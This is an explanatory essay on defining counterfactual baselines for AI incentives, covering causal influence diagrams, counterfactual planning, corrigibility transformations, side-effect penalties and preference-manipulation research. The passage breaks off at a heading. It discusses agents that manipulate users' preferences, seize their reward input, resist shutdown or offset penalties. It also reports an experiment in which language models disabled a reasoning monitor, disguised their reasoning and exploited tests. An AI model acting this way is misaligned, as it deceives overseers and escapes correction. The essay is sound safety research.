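# Baseline drift: whether an "unmodified world" can still be defined when AI systems are everywhere

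## What are standard incentives, and why do they refer to an unmodified world?

Baseline drift is a problem for AI safety proposals that would have an AI system act on the incentives it would face in a world it had not altered to suit itself. Applying such a rule requires describing that world, which gets harder as AI systems change prices, institutions and what people want.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) defines an *agent* as a system that optimises an objective function in an environment. An agent need not be humanlike; a program that picks whichever advertisement brings in the most clicks is one. The objective and the environment together produce secondary objectives, which are the agent's *incentives*. If clicks depend on people's moods, the program has an incentive to affect those moods. A *counterfactual* is a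 claim about what would have happened if something had been different. A *baseline* is the state or course of events with which people compare an AI's effects, or the incentives it faces.

"Standard incentives" has no settled definition in the literature. As a working definition, an agent's standard incentives are the rewards and penalties it would face if it had not altered the things that set them, such as prices, rules, ratings or people's wishes.

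Take an agent that gives advice and whose reward is the user's rating. It can work out better advice, which earns a 4. Or it can lower the user's standards, say by persuading the user that nobody could do better than a vague answer, and then give vague answers, which earns a 5. An agent that simply maximises its rating lowers the standards. Now hold the standards where they were before the agent got to work:

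| Plan | Rating under the standards the plan leaves behind | Rating under the user's original standards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give better advice | 4 | 4 |
| Lower the standards | 5 | 3 |

The vague answers earn 5 points, but 2 of those exist only because the agent changed the judge. Standard incentives leave out those 2 points, so better advice scores higher, with 4 points to the vague answers' 3.

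Punishing an agent for lowering standards would require someone to specify which user preferences are the right ones, as Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) point out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They would rather the agent had no systematic incentive to move preferences in any direction. Punishment may also fail if the agent can tamper with the machinery that computes its reward, because the altered machinery may no longer apply the penalty. If the agent can influence a market price, rewarding it for deliberately moving that price may amount to market manipulation.

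Nobody ever observes the 3, though, because the only users who rate the vague answers are those whose standards the agent has already lowered. To get the 3, a designer has to model the user as they were before the agent influenced them, and use that model to predict the rating. The rule therefore cannot rank the two plans without referring to an unmodified world. In this example, "unmodified" means only that this one agent has not changed the user's standards. The unmodified world still includes whatever effects friends, schools and other software have had on those standards.

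### Finding the incentive in a diagram

The standard formal tool is the causal influence diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses it to identify incentives from the structure of a problem. The diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Decision nodes represent what the agent chooses, utility nodes represent what it maximises, and the remaining nodes represent everything else in the model. Each arrow represents causal influence. For the advice agent, one arrow runs from the plan to the rating, since good advice pleases people. Another runs from the plan to the user's standards, and a third runs from those standards to the rating.

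Each node other than the decision has a function that computes its value from the nodes that point into it and a random term. Once the agent has a policy (a rule for choosing its action from what it observes), the result is an ordinary causal model. An analyst can then set one variable by hand and recompute the rest.

Write U(*a*, *x*) for the expected rating when the agent carries out plan *a* and the user's standards are *x*, and write *x*(*a*) for the standards that plan *a* leaves behind. Let *a*\* be the best plan, the one that maximises U(*a*, *x*(*a*)). The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on the standards if, for some other plan *d*,

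U(*a*\*, *x*(*d*)) ≠ U(*a*\*, *x*(*a*\*)).

The incentive exists if the rating changes when the agent keeps the optimal plan but the standards take the value they would have had under a different plan. If several policies tie for best, the inequality has to hold for all of them. Here *a*\* is lowering the standards, so the right-hand side is 5. If *d* is better advice, which leaves the standards unchanged, the left-hand side is 3, so the incentive exists. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a later post by Everitt, Fox and colleagues for a general audience, describes the same test another way. In that version, the agent is imagined to have two copies of its decision, one acting on the world only through the standards and the other acting in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy makes a difference to the reward.

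Everitt and colleagues also give a test that needs no numbers. They prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the utility. A designer has to break that path to remove the incentive.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts influence opinions and opinions influence clicks, so the system has an incentive to shift opinions, perhaps towards ones that make clicking more predictable. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changes the system makes to the user's opinions then no longer affect its reward, but it still has an incentive to serve content that people want. This depends on the model predicting what the original user would click,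 without any influence from earlier posts, so the original user serves as a baseline. They suggest training the model on posts offered one at a time.

The method has acknowledged limits. The diagram shows whether an incentive can exist but not how strong it is. The analyst must already know the causal relationships, and the diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time. This last limit matters most for baseline drift, which is about such changes.

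Farquhar and colleagues turn the diagnosis into a training objective. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate deliberately. An ordinary agent maximises U(*a*, *x*(*a*)), where *x* now stands for the delicate part of the world. Their agent maximises U(*a*, *x*(*ā*)), where *ā* is a default action. This is about as close as the literature comes to the working definition of standard incentives. The designer can estimate *x*(*ā*) by simulating a trusted default policy, by assuming some rule for how the delicate part tends to change, or by freezing it at its present value. The estimate must not depend on the agent's own action, even indirectly, or the agent will again have an incentive to manipulate the delicate part.

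In their toy example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects the 10. An agent that computes its rewards as though the person were still on the path gains nothing from pushing, so it takes the long way. But if the person ends up in the river for an unrelated reason, the same agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, because an agent should respond to the world as it is.

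### Counterfactual planning

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) reaches a similar result by a different method. It uses one diagram for the world the agent is in and another for the world in which it plans. The *learning world* contains the agent, its surroundings and a growing record of its observations. A learning system uses that record to build a function that predicts the result of each action. The *planning world* exists only inside the agent's computer. It starts from the current state of affairs, runs on the learned predictions, and contains the reward function. At each step, the agent finds the best policy in the planning world and carries out the resulting action in the real one.

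Normally a designer would make the planning world as accurate as possible. Counterfactual planning makes it wrong on purpose, in one chosen respect.

Holtman gives the example of an agent with an input terminal, where people can enter a corrected reward function when they find a mistake in the old one. The current function rewards making paperclips. The agent can make 10 paperclips, for a reward of 10 now and at most 10 in the next step. Or it can use its own actuators to enter a new function that always gives 10^10000, for a reward of 0 now and 10^10000 in the next step. If its planning world is accurate, the agent takes over the terminal. It would do so even if it had to fight people for control and had only a 1% chance of winning, because the reward is so large.

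The repair reroutes some arrows so that, in the altered planning world, every future reward comes from the function that was in the terminal at the start, whatever anyone types later. Seizing the terminal now earns 0 in the present step and adds nothing to later rewards, so the agent does better by making paperclips, which earns 10. The real terminal still works, and when people type in a correction, the agent's next planning world starts from the corrected function. For the advice agent, the same change would make future ratings depend on the user's current standards, and the rating for vague answers would drop to 3.

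Holtman claims only that this removes the *direct* incentive. The terminal's signal no longer matters to the agent, but an agent that makes paperclips could still use the terminal's metal. The suggested fix is to put the terminal far from the factory and keep the factory well supplied with scrap. Another problem is that the planning world contains predicted people whose terminal does not work. Holtman describes earlier simulations in which these people end up physically attacking the agent for that reason, with counter-intuitive effects on what the agent does in reality. Removing one influence from a model of the world therefore changes more than that influence, because everyone in the model reacts to the change.

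### The corrigibility transformation

A more recent construction protects the channel through which people correct an agent. A goal is *corrigible* if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid changes to that goal, shutdown included, when they arrive through designated channels. Most goals fail this test, since an agent that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives a recipe that turns nearly any goal into a corrigible one:

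1. Give the agent a way to refuse updates for free. Every action now has two versions, one that refuses any update arriving while the action is under way and one that accepts it.
2. For each action, predict the total future reward under the *original* goal if the agent took that action and refused updates.
3. Pay the agent that predicted amount for choosing the action, whether or not it actually refuses. Add a small bonus if it accepts.
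4. Make the agent care only about this immediate payment, and pay it after the agent has chosen but before it acts.

Because the agent can refuse an update without penalty, it gains nothing by avoiding the update in any way that leaves it worse off. The payment rule then ensures that it gains nothing by refusing either.

Hudson's example is an agent crossing a grid to reach a target. It must pass a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off to one side disables such requests. The values below are invented, but they follow the ordering Hudson describes, with a bonus of 1.

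| Action | Value under the original goal | Payment after the transformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept | 8 | 9 |

Under the transformed goal, going straight while accepting shutdown changes from the worst option to the best. Hudson proves that this goal is corrigible and does not reduce performance before the first update request. The result covers any original goal that places no intrinsic value on the agent keeping that goal. It also assumes, roughly, that the rest of the world responds to the agent's actions, not its goal. However, the recipe does not strictly discourage blocking updates when doing so requires no sacrifice, so disrupting the update machinery must require at least a slight one.

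Some evidence comes from an experiment in which Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to exploit the tests. When the models knew that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. That rate fell to 1.0% when they were instructed to pursue the transformed goal, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still exploited the tests about nine times in ten, roughly the same rate as before. The instruction was only a prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about what training on such a goal would do.

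The theory predicts the test-exploiting, which distinguishes Hudson's design from Holtman's. The transformation leaves the agent's other preferences among actions unchanged. If it were applied to the advice agent's raw rating, vague answers would still score 5 and better advice 4, and the agent would still lower the user's standards. But the agent would have no reason to resist when its owner noticed and corrected the goal. Since the transformation accepts nearly any goal, a designer could first hold the standards fixed and then apply it. The two designs also use different comparison worlds. Holtman's agent plans as if its control of the terminal brought no reward, while Hudson's receives the reward it would expect in a world where it could ignore every correction without penalty.

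### Influence without an incentive

Removing an agent's incentive to change something does not stop the agent from changing it, perhaps by accident. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman went further in 2021, arguing that an agent without a control incentive can behave just as if it had one when the protected variable carries information about something else that affects the reward.

For example, suppose every user of the advice agent whose standards have dropped has also got used to short answers. The designer uses a predictive model to estimate how a user with the *original* standards, but used to short answers, would rate the vague advice. No such user appears in the data, so two models can fit it equally well. One treats lowered standards as the cause of the high ratings and predicts 3, while the other treats familiarity with short answers as the cause and predicts 5. If the designer uses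 the second model, the agent lowers the user's standards even though the diagram shows no incentive to do so.

Everitt's group conceded the point. The word "instrumental" in the name of their concept distinguishes control as a means from control as a by-product, and *Agent Incentives* explicitly excludes side effects from its definition. Farquhar and colleagues answer that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate part of the world is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They conjecture that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and are pulled in many directions by different influences, but they admit that stability is hard to prove and a matter of degree.

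The condition fails in their own experiment, which simulates a recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grow more interested in whatever they see. Training without the incentive slowed this drift in preferences but did not stop it, and did no meaningful harm to accuracy. Even random recommendations shifted preferences somewhat, and accurate ones shift them faster because they show people the same topics more often. Hudson adds a similar caveat about corrigibility, that an agent that doesn't intend to prevent its shutdown may still do so by accident.

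So the objection limits what these methods can guarantee, but they still help. An agent with no incentive to lower standards will not search for new ways to lower them, and much of the danger from a capable optimiser comes from that search.

### The rest of the world

Another problem remains even if every variable is stable and every prediction is right. Each construction removes one agent's influence and accepts everything else as it stands. In Holtman's design, everything else enters through learned predictions, which the learning system fits to the agent's observations, including those of other AIs' behaviour. Hudson's proofs take the probabilities of each action's outcomes as given. Farquhar and colleagues replace the agent's own action with a default one and leave everyone else's unchanged.

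This is harmless when there is only one AI in the world, but when there are many, "everything else" is partly the work of other AIs. The ice-cream agent never pushes anyone, but it takes the short way whenever it finds the person in the river, and its calculation is the same whether the person slipped or another machine pushed them. Likewise, if a rival adviser has spent a year lowering the user's standards, the advice agent holds those lowered standards fixed as the "original" ones.

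The other systems will also change. *Incentives from a causal perspective* notes that the single-agent analysis can extend to several agents if all but one decision follows a fixed policy, but that this is often a poor assumption because policies adapt. For example, an adversary who learns that an agent has better information may behave more cautiously, which can leave the agent worse off for knowing more. The rival adviser might also use standard incentives, which its designers would have had to compute from a world that includes the advice agent.

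## Which comparison worlds have been proposed for a single AI?

Much of the work on choosing a baseline comes from research on side effects. A side effect is damage that an agent does while pursuing its goal because its designer didn't think to account for it in the reward. For example, a robot that takes the shortest route across a room may knock over a vase. Designers can't list every kind of damage in advance, so several researchers have proposed penalizing the agent for changing its surroundings in general. This requires them to define what counts as unchanged.

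Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the charge into a baseline and a measure of distance from it. At step t the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where r is the reward for the task, sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is the agent's action, s′ is the baseline state, d is the distance between the real state and the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase, because the detour costs less than the penalty, but still breaks eggs when someone has asked for an omelette.

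They compared three baselines:

| Baseline | Comparison state | What the designer assumes about everything else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | s₀, the world when the agent started | Nothing else changes, or nothing else ought to |
| Inaction | sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the world now if the agent had done nothing since it started | Everything else carries on, and someone can work out how it would have gone over the whole period |
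| Stepwise inaction | sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, the world now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action | Everything up to the previous step is normal, including the agent's own earlier effects |

The stepwise version came from Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, and Krakovna and colleagues adapted it.

### Sushi and vases on a conveyor belt

Each of these baselines can give an agent a bad incentive, and a conveyor belt is enough to show how.

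Suppose the belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who will eat it when it arrives. The agent's job is to reach a certain square, which it can do just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. Eating the sushi is irreversible. The starting-state baseline penalizes the agent once the dish is gone, even though someone else ate it, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

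The inaction baseline removes that incentive, since the person would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. But in another case, the belt is carrying a vase toward a fall, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase departs from the baseline, and the agent keeps incurring a penalty for it.

Suppose the vase would have broken at step 4 of a 20-step episode, and the agent loses 1 point for every step at which the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other. If the agent takes the vase off and leaves it alone, it loses a point at each step from 4 to 20 and finishes with 33. If it collects the 50 points and then puts the vase back, so that it breaks at step 6, it loses only two points and finishes with 48. Undoing the intended benefit in this way to reduce the penalty is called *offsetting*.

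The stepwise baseline penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it. Rescuing the vase changes what will happen to it, so the agent receives a penalty of 1 and is left with 49. Putting the vase back changes the outcome again and brings another penalty of 1, leaving 48, so the agent does better by stopping after the rescue.

That calculation looks ahead to what will happen to the vase, which a comparison of present states would miss. If an agent puts a vase *on* the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, just as it would be if the agent had done nothing. By the time it breaks, the comparison world branches off from a moment when the vase was already on the belt, so the vase breaks there too, and the agent is never penalized for the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use *inaction rollouts*, forecasts that run both worlds forward with the agent idle, and compare the two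 futures, giving less weight to later steps. Turner's group had compared the two futures at a single later step, which is simpler but misses anything that happens afterwards.

Repairing the stepwise baseline with rollouts requires forecasting how the rest of the world will behave for as long as the agent's actions have effects, instead of predicting only one step.

### What the experiments found

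The choice of distance measure matters as well. The simplest one asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* instead:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0),

where R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, and the sum runs over all the states in the set S. The result is the average loss of options compared with the baseline.

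Turner's group measured *attainable utility*, meaning how well the agent could do at a range of arbitrary goals. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, give the penalty for action a as

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ |Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is the best the agent could then achieve on goal i and ∅ means doing nothing now. If doing nothing leaves the agent able to earn 10 on each of two goals, and an action changes that to 8 and 13, the penalty is (2 + 3)/20, or 0.25. Gaining ability costs as much as losing it, which discourages the agent from accumulating power.

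Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in small *gridworlds*, simulated rooms in which an agent moves from square to square. The agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. On their scale, 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is the behaviour they wanted to avoid. These are the results for relative reachability, in the version that also counts the time needed to reach each state:

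| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty at all | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 | Performs well |
| Inaction | Near 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | Near 1 | Performs well |

In both rooms, an agent with the wrong baseline did far worse than an agent with no penalty, because the penalty led it to take the sushi or break the vase. In a third room, the agent had to push a box out of the way without jamming it in a corner. The simplest distance measure failed there and the other two succeeded, regardless of the baseline. In a fourth test, with an off switch, agents with the inaction baseline disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses of ability, but left it alone if the penalty counted gains as well.

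The stepwise baseline performed best overall, although a version of relative reachability that ignored travel time also worked with the inaction baseline. That version did not penalize taking a vase off a belt, because the action is reversible, so the AI had no penalty to offset.

These early results show which baseline works well when it is available. Krakovna and colleagues computed the outcomes of inaction from a perfect model of each room, but no one has a perfect model of a city or a market. They also tuned β separately for every penalty and room. The sushi eater had no plans and did not react to the agent.

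Naiff and Goel describe a loophole that matters more when there are several machines. Reachability and attainable utility measure only what the agent itself can do. An agent penalized for gaining power may be able to build a second agent that gains the power instead. Once the first agent no longer controls the second, the second agent's actions count as part of the first agent's environment.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

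These comparison worlds all treat inaction as harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so an agent that spills coffee in the car receives no penalty, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) extends the point to the ordinary inaction baseline. If the agent took over the wheel from a human at full speed, doing nothing from the start also leads to a crash. A designer can replace inaction with a safe default such as following the road, but must work out that default for each task. Lindner and colleagues regard finding such defaults as an open problem for any task that needs continuous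 control. The same problem would arise with any agent that people have come to depend on.

Lindner and colleagues also argue that people sometimes want offsetting. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline with rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. Under the inaction baseline, it would close the door, but in the conveyor belt example it would also put the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither baseline distinguishes offsetting that people want from offsetting they don't. Krakovna had suggested in later work keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues reply that this reward could be large enough to outweigh the penalties for real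 side effects, that many tasks have no finished state, and that the agent would then have a reason to resist shutdown.

Naiff and Goel favour a compromise in which the agent compares its plan with inaction over a short window. It would close a door it had just opened, but it would not try to reverse things it did long ago. They limit the window because other people and agents may since have made decisions that rely on an older change, so undoing it could cause severe harm. On this view, returning to an inaction baseline becomes more dangerous as the baseline ages, even if everyone agrees on what it was.

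Chaotic systems such as the weather pose a different problem, because even a small action eventually changes almost every detail of them. An agent that can predict this will find that every action takes the world far from the baseline, and the problem gets worse as its predictions improve. The agent then either does nothing or, if the designer lowers the penalty, becomes free to do real damage. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein made the now common suggestion of comparing the worlds on coarse features only. Naiff and Goel's examples are the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because chaos can affect coarse features too and an advanced system might do better by choosing its own features.

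Nayebi's more recent *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority. One is low-impact behaviour, for which the paper extends attainable utility preservation to work from the agent's beliefs, since a real agent rarely sees the whole state of the world.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare the agent with a world in which nobody deployed it. This can differ from a world with an idle agent, since a shop that installs an agent has probably not hired the clerk it would have hired otherwise. They therefore give the agent-free world its own rules for how events unfold, separate from the rules for what follows each action the agent could take. The *baseline value* is how good the future would be, by the designer's true preferences, if events continued from the present without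 the agent, and anything worse than that counts as detrimental.

They add an *orthogonal value* to distinguish a broken vase from a catastrophe. This is the value of a world whose course has nothing to do with what people want, such as a random arrangement of matter. Suppose the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. A robot that breaks a vase might leave the world at 99.9, while an agent that leaves it at 10 has undone most of what past human effort achieved.

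In this definition, "the present" is the moment when the agent becomes available. Human activity continues in the agent-free world, and so would that of any other AI. If an agent becomes available after other AI systems, the starting point already includes whatever those systems have done.

### What a person would have wanted anyway

An agent that aims to please people needs a baseline for their preferences as well as for objects such as vases, because people change their minds about the agent.

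Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, looked for a comparison world for recommender systems, which are software that chooses what to show people. Their ideal was the way a person's tastes would develop if that person could see all the available content and fully control how their own preferences changed. Because nobody can collect data from such a person, they used a recommender that picks items at random as a stand-in, and they called the changes it produces *natural preference shifts*.

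Carroll and colleagues scored each real recommender by how engaging its choices would be for the person the user would have become under random recommendations. A recommender that turns people into fans of one topic and then shows them that topic scores well on clicks but badly on this test. A second test used people's initial preferences, which is the starting-state baseline. Carroll and colleagues did not want to hold people to those preferences, so they combined both tests with ordinary engagement.

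The users were simulated, because no real data set records what people truly prefer. Each simulated user had a preference that could be drawn as a direction on a circle, and all of them started near 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues made users more predictable in certain regions of the circle, so that a recommender could raise engagement by herding people there. They compared *myopic* recommenders, which maximise engagement on the next choice only, with recommenders that used reinforcement learning to maximise it over the long term. Some versions were also penalised for unsafe shifts. The table gives average totals per user:

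| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement by changing users' preferences so much that its choices would have repelled them originally. The penalty reversed this and lowered engagement by about 2 points. The sum needs careful interpretation because the penalised systems were designed to maximise it. Their high totals show that an optimiser can stay close to the baseline, but not whether the baseline is a good one.

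In practice a company would have to estimate natural preferences from past behaviour. Carroll and colleagues tried this with a model given only a record of what simulated users had been shown and had chosen. The model estimated that the unpenalised long-term recommender scored 2.05 on natural preferences, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, so the estimates could be used to choose the better of the two, but they did not show that the unpenalised one was doing harm.

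A random recommender is also not fully neutral, because its choices depend on what is in the catalogue. The method removes one recommender's selection but keeps the catalogue, the other recommenders and everything else that shapes people's tastes. If AI systems wrote most of the catalogue, the "natural" shifts would be towards what they wrote.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models preferences that can change. The standard model of a learning agent, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. The paper's *Dynamic Reward* version adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function. An action can change θ along with the rest of the world, so the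 agent can influence which reward function is used to evaluate it.

In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown them at +100. If the AI stops, Bob returns to his natural state.

If doing nothing scores 0 and the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories ten times in a row, scoring each showing by Bob's preferences at the time gives a total of −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. The same ten showings total −1,000 under his original preferences and +1,000 under his preferences as a conspiracy theorist, so no policy is best under both.

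The model doesn't say which Bob is right. One can keep every number and tell a different story, in which the influence looks welcome. Carroll and colleagues therefore compared eight notions of alignment, each of which settles the question in its own way:

| Notion | Whose ratings count | Result if Bob starts in his natural state | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Influence him, given three steps or more | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
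| Final reward | Bob's at the end | Influence him, even with one step | Ignores all his earlier views |
| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Do nothing | Locks in whatever he wanted at the start |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob's at each moment, had the AI done nothing | Do nothing | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, with the AI barred from changing how his preferences develop | Do nothing | Often leaves nothing else the AI may do |
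| Myopic reward | Bob's now, for the next step only | Do nothing | Makes the AI less capable, and can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those of whichever Bob the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Someone has to justify the pick |
| Unambiguous desirability | Those of every Bob the AI could bring about | Do nothing | Often leaves nothing else the AI may do |

If Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the start, initial reward gives the AI an incentive to keep him one. Retraining the system on his latest preferences may not help, because he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

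Three of the eight objectives depend on a world in which the AI does nothing. Of these, natural shifts reward comes closest to standard incentives, since it rates the AI's actions by preferences the AI did not cause. It can still lead to bad outcomes. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but he never acts on it if left alone. The AI could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then hate it. Because Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet if the AI had done nothing, this objective favors pushing him to become one and keeping him one even though he is miserable.

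Unambiguous desirability asks for more. A policy π qualifies only if

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(π₀) for every θ,

where EUθ is the expected total reward as judged in cognitive state θ, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. Every version of the person has to find the AI at least as good as its absence. Among the policies that qualify, the designer picks one that no other beats, meaning that no alternative is better for one version of the person and at least as good for the rest. The other seven notions can all lead to policies that fail this test. But in Bob's case the only policy that passes is doing nothing, since his natural self objects to a single showing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. When inaction is the only option left, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

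Their analysis assumes that the designer knows exactly how preferences change and that the rest of the world follows fixed rules, responding to the AI's actions in a known way. Even with these assumptions, it reaches no clean answer. Suppose the rules include a second recommender that would show Bob conspiracy theories whenever the first one doesn't. Bob then "naturally" becomes a conspiracy theorist after one step. From then on, the natural shifts objective gives the first recommender +100 each time it shows him a conspiracy theory, even though that recommender is unchanged.

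### The dispute over doing nothing

Max Harms, an alignment researcher, used the same comparison in 2024 in an attempt to define corrigibility mathematically. The definition scored an AI's policy as

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V|π), P(V|π₀)).

The first factor measures how much the AI adds to people's power to get what they value through their own actions. The second compares the values V that people would probably hold under the AI's policy with those they would probably hold if the AI did nothing. It equals 1 when the two match and falls towards 0 as they diverge. Harms offered this second factor as a stopgap and said it seemed a bad choice, since it would discourage an AI even from talking with someone about the history of philosophy. Harms later warned that the whole formalism was critically flawed.

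Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thought that Harms had understated the problem. He argued that even plain, true information can change what a person wants, so an AI under this rule could hardly tell anyone anything. Harms replied that the rule covered only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not plans. The AI could tell someone that a shop had closed, even though this would change their plan to go there. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the criticism.

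The distinction allows a lot of everyday help, but it doesn't fully answer Byrnes's objection. Harms agreed that true facts can also change terminal values, and he saw an AI that warps someone's values through a series of facts as one of the dangers. The rule doesn't distinguish that AI from a good teacher if both change what a person ultimately cares about. Byrnes argues more broadly that nobody has found a principled line between counsel and manipulation, partly because people's goals are unsettled to begin with.

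Harms also conceded a separate difficulty, caused by other influences on the person. If someone else would have manipulated the person while the AI stood idle, the manipulated values are the baseline, and an AI that protected the person would be moving them away from it. In the extreme case, the AI might carry out the manipulation itself to make the person match the baseline.

Harms had already described a version of this in which the other influence is an AI. If an AI did nothing, its owners would presumably switch it off and build one that worked. If that replacement would have changed the owners' values over the years, then the first AI, which aims for the values its owners would have had without its help, would have a reason to make the same changes.

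As a fix, Harms suggests imagining that the AI does nothing for the present moment only, as if it had frozen for a minute. Nobody could build a replacement in that time, and people's current values would be almost the same with or without the freeze, so the AI can defend them against manipulation when they ask. This is the stepwise baseline applied to values. It accepts whatever people value by the time of each comparison, so small changes can accumulate even though each one counts as minor.

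## Is a world without AI well defined?

The comparison worlds described so far each leave out one AI, or one of its actions. If other AIs have already changed prices and tastes, a designer may want to leave out all of them. The *all-removal baseline* is the world without any AI of the kind in question. Measuring such a world is hard, partly because few untouched control groups remain. But before anyone can measure it, "without AI" has to pick out one world, or at least a manageable set of worlds.

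The phrase has at least three readings. Let Aₜ be the amount of AI in use in year t:

- **AI was never invented.** Aₜ = 0 in every year.
- **AI stayed at its level on a given date**, say 1 January 2023. Aₜ keeps its 2023 value in every later year.
- **AI is switched off today.** Aₜ = 0 from now on, and the earlier values stand.

The last of these applies the stepwise inaction baseline to every AI at once. "Never invented" is the inaction baseline with its starting point moved back to the invention of AI.

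### One programmer in three worlds

Suppose an AI agent assigns work to a junior programmer at a software firm, and its reward is the market value of the work the programmer does each hour. The designer gives the agent prices from a world without AI to keep it from acting on prices that AI systems have altered. The figures below, in dollars per hour, are illustrative.

| World | Writing routine code | Checking an assistant's suggestions | Repairing code that nobody on the staff wrote | Junior's pay |
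| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI never invented | 40 | No such task | 30 | 30 |
| AI held at its 2023 level | 25 | 35 | 30 | 28 |
| AI switched off today | 60 | No such task | 90 | 60 |

The agent's incentive differs in each row. If AI had never existed, beginners would still have the routine work, so the agent assigns that. With AI at its 2023 level, the agent has the programmer check the AI's suggestions. If AI disappeared today, firms would lose the tools but keep years of machine-written code that no employee had read, so the agent assigns repairs. Whether a wage counts as low also depends on the row. A wage of $29 an hour is a dollar below the going rate in the first row, a dollar above it in the second, and less than half of it in the third.

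Even these readings need more detail. "Never invented" requires a definition of AI that settles whether spam filters and search rankings count. A freeze in 2023 could apply to the models or to their use, and the difference matters because firms could keep finding new uses for old models for years. A switch-off today requires a choice of when to measure the effects, because pay an hour later could be very different from pay ten years later.

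Individuals are also hard to compare between our world and one without AI. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger can change the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds and so produce a different child. If AI research had never begun in the 1950s, a particular junior programmer working today would almost certainly not exist. We can still ask what junior programmers in general would earn in that world, but not what that programmer would earn.

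### Lewis: the most similar world

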